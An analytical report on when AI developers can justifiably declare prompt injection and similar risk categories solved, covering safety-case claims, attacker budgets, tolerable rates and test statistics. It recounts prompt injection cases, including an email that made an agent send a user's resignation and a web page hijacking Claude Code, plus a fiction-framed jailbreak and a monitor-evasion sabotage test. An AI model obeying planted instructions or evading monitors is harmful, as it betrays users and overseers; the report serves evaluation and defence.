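# When is it justified to declare an AI risk category solved?

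## From open research problem to routine control

A risk category is a named kind of AI failure, such as chatbots stating falsehoods, that an AI company or public oversight body tracks as one item. While a category is open, researchers are still looking for ways to control the failure. Closure is the institution's decision that it knows enough to stop treating the category as an open research problem and hand it to routine control, which means a known safeguard with an owner, a measured performance and a maintenance schedule. Engineers in spaceflight and nuclear power, and health officials fighting infectious disease, faced similar decisions long before AI developers did. Closing a category too early takes attention off a danger that is still there, but never closing any keeps researchers on problems that maintenance staff could handle.

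People already disagree about whether prompt injection is solved. An AI agent is a system that acts for its user, for instance by opening web pages or sending emails. In a prompt injection, the agent reads content with instructions planted in it and follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a December post about its AI web browser, said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Seven months later, The Decoder published *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a news article about Claude Opus 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests, no attack had worked in any of 129 browser scenarios when a set of extra safeguards called Auto Mode was on.

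Both statements are defensible. OpenAI denied that anyone would *fully* solve the problem and compared it to online scams, which nobody expects to end but which banks and police can hold down to a level most people tolerate. The Decoder reported a rate for one model, in one kind of product, with one setting switched on. That rate can be zero in July's tests while the underlying weakness remains, because attackers will try new methods after the tests.

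Anthropic's staff used weaker words than the headline. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the report of test results and known risks published with the model, still listed preventing prompt injection among the company's highest priorities. A few weeks before the headline, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quoted Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

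### Three failures

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with two other failures, and the differences affect what closure would take.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot asked for books on beekeeping may recommend a title that does not exist, even though nobody has attacked the system.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a chatbot declines to explain how to steal a car. The user then asks for a thriller scene in which a thief talks an apprentice through the theft, and the chatbot writes out the steps.

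OpenAI published its own example of prompt injection, which its automated attack software had found. An email with planted instructions sat in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. A developer can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying jailbreaks, but whoever wrote a poisoned web page may have no account to suspend, and as Anthropic points out, a single page can compromise any agent that reads it. Hallucinations involve no attacker who adapts to the defence, which should make their rate easier to measure. The rate can still rise from one model to the next, though. Anthropic found that Opus 5 hallucinated slightly more factual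 claims than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall.

### What closure changes inside an institution

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for its most severe risks, is a good public record of the work a risk category receives while it is on a list. OpenAI limits the list to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The entries are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. None of the three failures above has its own entry, and jailbreaks appear only as a way around one of the safeguards. For each entry, OpenAI commits to maintaining a threat model (a statement of who might cause the failure, with what access, skill and number of attempts), measuring the capability at each deployment the framework covers, preparing safeguards, and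 publishing results for major releases. OpenAI is preparing another version of the list, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Closing a risk category would withdraw or reduce most of that. Researchers would move to other problems, and an engineering team would take over the safeguard. Outsiders have trouble seeing this happen. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. Even on the newspaper's account, this was a reorganisation, since moving people between teams doesn't remove a category from the list. A category can also stay formally open after the last person working on it has left, which seems more worrying.

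Funding changes along with staffing. Research money pays for the search for attacks and failures that nobody has seen yet, while maintenance money keeps known defences running. According to its December post, OpenAI had trained an AI attacker to look for new kinds of prompt injection, so it was still paying for research. Open problems can also hold up other work. eWeek reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of one type of training while it strengthened its safeguards, and a company in that position has an obvious reason to want some of its problems closed.

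Testing becomes less frequent and less inventive once a category moves to routine control. A team repeats known tests on a schedule or when the system changes, whereas researchers working on an open category keep building harder tests. OpenAI's framework already partly reflects this change, since the company expects to reuse safeguards across deployments and to need little new stress-testing for most of them. Outsiders could easily misread such a change. Anthropic, for example, stopped reporting a prompt injection benchmark, a standard set of test attacks, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases and the results no longer showed differences between them. It replaced the benchmark with a more demanding one. Without a published replacement, readers could hardly have known whether the company had retired a test or closed the category.

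Public reporting on prompt injection is recent. When Anthropic published success rates by product type and number of attempts, VentureBeat noted that for years nobody had put numbers on the risk. The reporting has continued since the "solved" headline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated two months after Opus 5, reports that the new model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it includes. If the category were declared solved, Anthropic could cut this reporting to a sentence, and outsiders would lose the figures they need to check whether the declaration was justified.

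Customers would notice the change in the product's warnings and advice. Since February 2026, ChatGPT has carried an "Elevated Risk" label that warns users before actions such as opening external links, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI also advises people who use its browser agent to stay logged out of websites where they can, to read confirmation requests before approving them, and to give narrow instructions. If a company declares the problem solved, it has little reason to keep giving this advice, and users have little reason to follow it. Users will give agents more access and check their work less, so the declaration can increase the harm from each remaining failure even if the failure rate doesn't change.

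### Four things people mean by "solved"

In the strictest sense, a risk is solved when the system's design makes the failure impossible. OpenAI offers something close to this for one harm that prompt injection can cause, the theft of a user's data. A ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain tools, so that web browsing, for example, uses only stored copies of pages and sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. An attacker therefore can't use a browsing request to smuggle out a user's data. Users lose some features in this mode, and prompt injection itself remains possible. According to the help page that Willison (2026) quoted in June, instructions planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong.

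Supporting this kind of claim requires an argument about the design and a check that the software follows that design. Failed attacks add little support, and a single working attack refutes the claim. OpenAI's pessimism is most justified for this kind of claim. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes George Chalhoub of University College London as saying that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Without that boundary, it is hard to guarantee that an agent will treat an email only as something to read.

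Other people use "solved" to mean that the failure still happens, but below the tolerable rate. In this report, the tolerable rate is the highest failure rate the institution has said in advance it will accept.

Committing to the limit in advance matters because a limit chosen after the results are in will tend to fit them. The evidence is a measurement under conditions that resemble real use. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, the measurement has to include adaptive attackers, who study the defence and change the attack in response. The Decoder's headline fits this meaning, although the article gives no limit. A result of zero successful attacks still needs one, because the true rate could be somewhat above zero, and some of the same attacks did succeed without Auto Mode.

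A developer may instead accept that failures will occur and promise to catch and repair them fast enough. In its December post, OpenAI says a full solution is unlikely and describes a "rapid response loop" in which it finds new attacks, retrains the model against them and ships the fix. To support the claim, a developer would need to know what share of incidents its monitoring misses, how long detection and repair take, and how much damage accumulates in the meantime. The claim also holds only for harms that can be repaired afterwards. A user can withdraw a resignation letter but cannot recall tax documents from a thief. This distinction appears in OpenAI's own framework, where one of the five criteria for tracking a capability is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

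Finally, "solved" can mean merely that a category has been removed from the list of tracked risks. OpenAI removed persuasion, the risk that models manipulate people's beliefs, when it revised its framework in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria, which require severe harm as the company defines it, and that it would handle them through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It did not claim to have made models less persuasive. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal. Removing a category is no evidence that a failure has become rarer, so an institution that does this should give its reason in writing and name whoever is now responsible for the risk. OpenAI gave a reason and named other policies, but a reader who compared only the old and new lists could easily conclude that the problem had been solved.

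### Closing a category and releasing a product

Developers often release products with open problems. In November 2025, while it was offering a browser agent, Anthropic acknowledged in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". The release was consistent with that admission because a release decision concerns one product, with its particular safeguards and users, and the developer decides again for the next one. Closing a risk category also covers products that nobody has built yet, and the closure stands until someone reopens the category.

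Developers' own procedures separate the decision to release a product from the assessment of a risk category. OpenAI's internal advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient "for the proposed deployment". Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report that covers all its models together. A developer can even release a product while its assessment of a category gets worse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rated Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and described the stronger safeguards the company was preparing for the release. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with a *System Card* (2026) that raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

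The opposite mistake is to treat a good result for one product as a result for the whole category. The Decoder included the qualifier "browser-based" in its headline. Five weeks after that headline appeared, the security researcher Johann Rehberger was getting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*). Claude Code was using Opus 5 with Auto Mode on.

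## Writing down the claim before judging it

The Decoder's headline and Johann Rehberger's attack don't contradict each other, because they concerned different products. An institution can prevent this kind of confusion by writing its claim in a fixed form before anyone looks at the results:

> In system S, against threat model A with budget B, harm of severity L occurs at a rate below p, and the claim lapses if C happens.

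For a browser agent, the claim might cover the current model with every safeguard switched on, facing an outsider who can publish web pages and gets ten tries at each task. It might then say that the outsider makes the agent send a user's money or private data to a stranger in fewer than 1 in 30,000 encounters with planted instructions. The claim lapses if the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards, or if anyone demonstrates an attack that succeeds more often than the claim allows. In safety engineering, a claim like this is the main claim of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

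Developers already write down much of this for their gravest risks. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models contains a threat model, the models covered, numbered claims and a list of limitations. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview likewise opens with the threat model, the model covered and its current uses. The weakest part is p, which Anthropic states in words, for instance that the expected harm from known misalignment "is low". Two people can agree that a risk is low while one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that regulators in other industries hardly ever state a risk limit in words alone.

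### The system

A claim about how well Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resists attacks means very little unless it specifies the task. Anthropic tested the model for its system card using Shade, an automated attacker from the testing company Gray Swan that refines its attacks based on what works. Shade never succeeded in coding tasks, but it did much better when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface.

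| Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| Coding, with safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

In extended thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it acts. The right-hand column gives the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. In a browser and without safeguards, a different attacker with ten attempts succeeded in 2.06% of scenarios.

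The two settings used different attackers, although VentureBeat described the contrast as the same attack moved from one setting to the other. Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker for the graphical interface because Opus 4.6's predecessor had already held the original one to 0%. With extended thinking, Opus 4.6 also held the original to 0%. Some of the gap between the two settings therefore comes from the attacker, but the published figures don't show how much.

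S also has to include anything the developer has added around the model. When a filter in Claude Fable 5.1 detects a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding test of Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attacks succeeded, but Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A claim that Fable 5.1 resisted every attack on the requests it answered would be true, but of little use to a customer whose requests go to Opus 4.8.

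The fallback probably also explains why Opus 5 looked worse in September than in July. Anthropic first found that 0.56% of attempts on this test succeeded. The rate rose to 2.68% once the testers included the fallback, which handled 57% of Opus 5's requests. Another model, Sonnet 5, never fell back, and its rate stayed at 0.3%.

### The attacker and the number of attempts

By April, attacks in Anthropic's automated browser test almost never succeeded against Opus 4.6. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, then attacked the same model in more complex web environments. They succeeded at least once in 80.41% of 148 environments without extra safeguards, and in 7.43% with them.

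In that comparison, the environments had changed as well as the attacker. Anthropic reported a cleaner comparison in September, using a version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 coding scenarios, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. With probes, which are detectors that check incoming content for planted instructions, it rose from 0.39% to 18.21%. If a company had left A out of its claim, its staff could still have said the claim held, because the old attacker still failed nearly every time.

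A threat model can also be too harsh. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's conditions "highly permissive", since Shade practises on the same scenarios that are in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting, and each further attempt makes detection more likely. So the 90.93% figure doesn't predict what will happen to customers. Still, anyone with a subscription can practise against their own copy of a product, so the assumption is less far-fetched than it may sound. The institution should justify its choice of attacker in writing before it knows which choice produces the better number.

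The claim should state the attacker's attempt budget separately because one test can yield two very different success rates. In Anthropic's July coding results for Opus 5, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, it succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. The per-attempt rate suits an attacker who emails the same text to a thousand strangers and gets one try at each. An attacker who wants a particular company's files will keep trying, so the per-scenario rate is the relevant one.

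Testers have to measure both the success rate for a single attempt and the rate over many attempts, because the second can't reliably be calculated from the first. If every attempt had the same independent chance $q$ of succeeding, then $n$ attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1 - (1 - q)^n$. With $q$ at 0.56% and $n$ at 200, that comes to about 67%, roughly twice what the testers saw. The observed rate was lower because the successes clustered in a minority of scenarios, while in the other 27 all 200 attempts failed.

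### Severity, units and expiry

If a claim doesn't specify severity, trivial and serious failures count equally. One benchmark that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6 counts leaks of confidential data, unauthorised payments, forbidden content and "competing objectives" as successful attacks. An agent that slants a summary could in principle get the same score as one that empties a bank account. The benchmark in Anthropic's more recent system cards focuses on irreversible harms, such as data theft, data destruction and unintended payments, which makes its attack success rate easier to interpret.

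A more severe harm should also require a lower p. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where a tenfold rise in deaths lowers the acceptable probability a hundredfold. The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for an accident that kills 100.

A rate also needs a unit. Aviation regulators count per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year, and a percentage without such a unit is ambiguous. Scope matters too, because separate limits add up. For rocket launches, American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If a company split prompt injection into coding, browsing, email and graphical interfaces, and allowed one success a month in each, it would allow four a month in total, even though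 nobody had chosen that number.

Without a lapse condition, people will keep applying the claim to untested systems. In one graphical-interface test without safeguards, Anthropic found that single attempts succeeded 0.46% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 7.14% of the time against its successor, Opus 4.8. An institution that had closed the category at a 1% limit based on Opus 4.7 would have been wrong once Opus 4.8 came out. A claim can also stop holding when attackers improve. The standard version of Shade could no longer find successful coding attacks on the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version for the Opus 4.8 tests, and Anthropic told readers not to compare the results with earlier ones.

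Anthropic has published lapse conditions for a different risk, sabotage by its own models. According to VentureBeat, the company's conclusions about Opus 4.6 would no longer hold if a model scored above 60% on a test of completing suspicious tasks without alerting a monitor, or if fewer than 25 technical staff had meaningful visibility into a model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 scored 18% on the test. The staffing condition seems worth copying for prompt injection, because declaring a risk solved moves people to other work.

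### Four ways to set the tolerable rate

Many safety regulators publish a numerical limit on risk. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues point out that a numerical limit stops a company from choosing a limit to fit its results, can express different risks in the same units, and leaves engineers free to choose the safeguards.

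A company that can't adjust the limit then has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. The limits can also look more scientific than they are. Most regulators appear to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, and their limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion.

Another method comes from British safety law, which requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators often apply the rule between two fixed limits. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce them, and risks below the lower limit need no further work. The advantage of ALARP is that operators must keep improving after they have met the upper limit. Critics say it is vague,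 encourages harmful caution and holds back innovation.

ALARP makes it hard to declare a risk solved, because the end point moves whenever a cheaper safeguard appears. But it also exposes trade-offs that a fixed limit can hide. When Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, false alarms in production fell to a fifteenth of their old rate, while the number of test scenarios with a successful attack rose from one to three out of 389. That increase is too small to mean much, but if it were real, a strict enough limit would forbid the change. Under ALARP, the company could defend the change by counting the users whom false alarms had interrupted.

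Comparison with human performance is probably the most intuitive method for AI agents. If a human assistant would fall for one scam email in a thousand, an agent that falls for one in two thousand looks like an improvement, and people already trust human assistants with their inboxes. But someone has to measure the human rate under comparable attacks and decide whether the baseline is a distracted employee or a well-trained one. Human mistakes are also fairly independent, whereas one planted text can fool many copies of a model, so an agent with half the human failure rate could still cause much larger incidents. The comparison looks fairer for hallucination, where testers can put the same questions to people and models, and no attacker is searching for a weakness that copies of a model share.

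An institution can also compare the new technology with whatever it replaces, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in 1983 when it compared nuclear power with coal. The comparison addresses whether the change leaves people safer, which is presumably what the public cares about. But the baseline is hard to choose. A browser agent replaces a person using an ordinary browser, where instructions planted for an AI have no effect, so any agent fails if the comparison covers only prompt injection. The same agent might pass if the comparison covers all online fraud.

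When AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the added risk in absolute rather than relative terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. They find it unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems already in use. They also warn against including the risk that competitors' future systems will add, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

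For prompt injection, the best of these options seems to be a fixed limit on risk, with any risk below it kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Attackers can change their methods faster than anyone can redo a comparison with people or older technology, and the institution would find it hard to revise a published limit quietly.

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, and to use risk thresholds to help set them. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, while a capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards. Risk thresholds are more principled, but estimates of AI risk are unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from, and because companies know the models while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues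 would also prefer regulators to set the limits, because the public bears the harm.

Their main concern in 2024 was large-scale harm, such as biological attacks, which nobody can test realistically. Testers can collect far more data on prompt injection (Shade's coding test alone involves 8,000 attempts per configuration), so they can rely more on a numerical limit there. But a measured rate that jumps from 2.68% to 90.93% when the attacker improves is not yet a reliable estimate of risk.

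### From a monthly limit to a rate per encounter

People will probably find it easier to agree on a tolerable number of incidents than on a percentage, so it makes sense to start from incidents and work back. Suppose that users run 10 million agent sessions a day, that 1 session in 10,000 meets a planted instruction, and that the institution will accept one successful attack a month. All three numbers are invented. They give 1,000 encounters a day, or 30,000 in a 30-day month:

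$$p = \frac{1}{30{,}000} \approx 0.0033\%$$

Many published rates are far higher. With its updated browser safeguards and without extended thinking, Opus 4.6 let through 0.08% of attempts in Anthropic's test, which would mean 24 successes a month at this exposure. The 9.7% rate in the graphical interface would mean about 2,900. Real rates should be lower, since most planted instructions in real use are probably weaker than the test attacks, but the developer would need evidence that the real rate is 24 times lower than even the 0.08% figure. With Auto Mode on, Opus 5 let through none of 1,290 attempts, but it would take tens of thousands of attempts to show that a rate is as low as 0.0033%.

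The calculation is only as reliable as its exposure figure. If 1 session in 1,000 meets a planted instruction, the tolerable rate drops to 0.00033%. Exposure also depends partly on how vulnerable the agent is, because attackers will plant more instructions if the attacks work. The assumed exposure therefore belongs in C, so that the claim lapses when the number of sessions, or the share that meet an attack, exceeds the figure used in the calculation.

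A monthly average also doesn't show whether successful attacks are spread out or clustered. The average is the same if one user loses data every month as it is if 1,000 users lose data on a single afternoon once every 83 years. An institution that considers 1,000 simultaneous victims worse than 1,000 separate ones, as the Dutch nuclear limits imply for deaths, needs an additional, stricter limit for attacks that hit many users at once.

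## How much a clean test result shows

Opus 5 with Auto Mode on had no failures in Anthropic's test of 129 browser scenarios. Its true failure rate could be zero, but a browser agent that fails in 1% of scenarios would still have about a 27% chance of getting the same result.

Statisticians have a simple way to find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible. Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability $p$. Then $n$ trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

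$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting runs of operations without complications. The paper gave it for series of more than 30 patients, since the approximation is poor for very small samples. The limit of $3/n$ means that any higher true rate would have produced at least one failure in at least 95% of test runs of that length. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the true rate lies below $3/n$.

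The limit for the browser test is 3/129, or about 2.3%. Each scenario allowed ten attempts, so an attacker with ten tries might still beat the agent in as many as 1 in 43 similar scenarios. The earlier example allowed one successful attack a month, which set a limit of 0.0033%. Showing that an agent meets that limit would take about 90,000 clean, independent trials, roughly 700 times as many scenarios as Anthropic ran.

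The test is also weak evidence on whether Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both use Auto Mode. Attackers broke one of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8, which gives an upper limit of about 3.6% by the same kind of calculation, compared with 2.3% for Opus 5. These limits are too close to show which model is safer. Without safeguards, the attackers broke 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and 81 against Opus 4.8, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

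The results without safeguards also suggest that the zero was due in large part to Auto Mode, although The Decoder's headline credited Opus 5. Another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, failed in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with Auto Mode on.

### Why 1,290 attempts are not 1,290 trials

The rule of three applies here to the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Counting every attempt would wrongly lower the limit to 0.23%.

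This clustering appears in the coding results described earlier and in the other two settings. The table shows Anthropic's July results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards. The last column shows how many scenarios would have had at least one success if the same number of successes had been spread randomly across scenarios.

| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Expected if attempts were independent |
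|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts each | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts each | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

The graphical interface is the extreme case. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. Attempts at one scenario share the same task, tools and place for the attacker's text, and the attacker builds later attempts on earlier ones. Testers therefore learn much less from the hundredth failure in a scenario than from the first failure in a new one.

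Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If there are $m$ attempts per scenario and $\rho$ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then $N$ attempts are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the browser test without safeguards, about 48 successes fell into 11 scenarios. Even if they were spread evenly over those 11, $\rho$ comes out at about 0.35, and the 1,290 attempts were worth about 310 independent trials. If outcomes cluster as much with Auto Mode on, the upper limit on the per-attempt rate is about 1%. Nobody can check that assumption from the July results, since there were no successes to cluster.

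The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are probably noise, but a company or a critic could quote only the one that supports its case. Publishing both rates, along with the number of scenarios, makes that harder.

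In one public experiment, the trials depended on each other in a different way. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Fernando Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an open invitation to email an assistant built on Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. If the emails were independent trials, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.05% per email. But the assistant at first read the emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval noticed this and had the assistant start afresh with each email. The emails before that change are weak evidence of how the assistant would treat a single malicious message in an otherwise ordinary inbox.

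### When a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic retired Agent Red Teaming (ART), the benchmark mentioned earlier, for this reason. Saturation might mean that the problem has gone away or that the test has become too easy, and running the same test more times can't show which.

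Anthropic's replacement is a benchmark for indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. Contestants searched for attacks in 28 scenarios, and the organisers kept 1,130 of those that tended to work on more than one model. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

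The new benchmark can still rank developers, but only roughly, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and competitors' models as publicly available, with whatever safeguards they had. Opus 5 has little room left to improve on the benchmark. The set of attacks is also fixed, so the score measures resistance to attacks that people had already found. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security", so it also runs tests with adaptive attackers.

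Other developers have also reported saturated tests. OpenAI's July post *GPT-Red* (2026) said that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and presented an AI attacker trained to find weaknesses at greater scale. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind dated the saturation of early, fixed attacks to mid-2025. They thought that even human attackers might be running out of successful attacks by autumn 2026, especially against Google's Gemini models. Yet a more capable automated attacker reliably got models to follow planted instructions, including models that had looked robust on public benchmarks.

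Part of the difference may come from the attacker's goals. Kurakin and colleagues used random, harmless actions. A model might refuse to send money to a stranger because it recognises fraud, yet still obey most other instructions it finds in a web page. Harmless goals test the underlying weakness more directly, because they show whether the model can tell its user's instructions from someone else's when the instructions don't look suspicious. But they don't show how often harmful attacks would succeed, since a model that obeys a harmless planted instruction might still refuse a dangerous one. Someone judging a claim about stolen data needs the results for data theft, and should treat a high attack success rate on harmless goals as a reason to doubt that good results on data theft will last.

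### How far testing alone can go

Automated attackers such as Shade make 90,000 trials feasible. Engineers of safety-critical software faced a much harder version of the problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked how low a failure rate anyone could demonstrate for complex software before using it. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a single computer would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate that rate.

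Finding and fixing faults during testing can bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054.

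Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures first. As testers remove them, the remaining faults take longer to find and matter less individually, but there can be a great many of them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults are a bigger problem in AI agents than in aircraft, where a rare combination of inputs stays rare, because an attacker who discovers one can use it every day.

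Each repair might introduce a new fault, so clean test results from before the repair no longer count in full. For example, when a developer retrains a model against a newly found attack, the retraining changes the model's behaviour in ways nobody can list completely.

All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a prediction holds only if the test cases are statistically representative of what the system will encounter, and that the same software can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another. Anthropic's staff did not sample the web at random for the 129 browser environments. They selected ones in which the agent was certain to see the attack, and professional attackers wrote the attacks. The test is therefore probably harder than a typical encounter with a planted instruction. It is much less clear whether it is harder than the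 encounters that matter most, in which a skilled attacker wants one company's files.

Computers have become far cheaper since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. They thought their main message still held, because once there are enough trials, the weak point becomes the equipment that runs them and the check that decides whether each one passed. A checker that misses one successful attack in ten at random raises the upper limit by only about a tenth, but if it misses every attack of a certain kind, even a million clean trials provide no evidence about that kind.

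Littlewood and Strigini cite a similar conclusion from Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, who argued in 1993 that nobody could feasibly quantify the reliability of life-critical software. Some practitioners concluded that engineers should stop asking for numbers. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, and also reject the fixed limits that later writers attributed to them, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. How much a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence it can collect and the money it has for testing. If the evidence falls short of the requirement, the developer can hold the system back, or those responsible can openly accept a weaker requirement. For prompt injection, the second option would mean saying that the evidence supports a limit of about 2% per scenario and defending that limit.

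### What a prior adds

The rule of three ignores everything except the trials. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate that expresses what someone believed before the test, and then updates it with the results. For rates, statisticians often use a family of distributions written Beta$(a, b)$. Such a prior carries about as much weight as having already seen $a$ failures in $a + b$ trials. After $n$ clean trials, it becomes Beta$(a, b+n)$, and the expected failure rate is

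$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much prior knowledge can change a risk estimate. Its example is a contrast agent, which radiologists inject into patients before some scans. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the old one's, but nobody with medical knowledge would think a risk that high was likely. Winkler and colleagues used a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. With that prior, the upper limit after 167 clean cases was 0.11%, and the expected risk was 0.022%.

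That prior carried only as much weight as 28 patients, yet it lowered the limit sixteenfold, which makes priors useful but also suspect. Using a "noninformative" prior, meant to express ignorance, doesn't avoid the need to choose, because different priors of this kind gave upper limits from almost zero to 1.8% for the same 167 patients. When a test produces no failures, the data are too weak to override the assumptions. An institution that relies on a prior should therefore publish it, along with the reasons for it, before the test.

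For an AI agent facing attackers, I would be wary of a prior based only on earlier test results.

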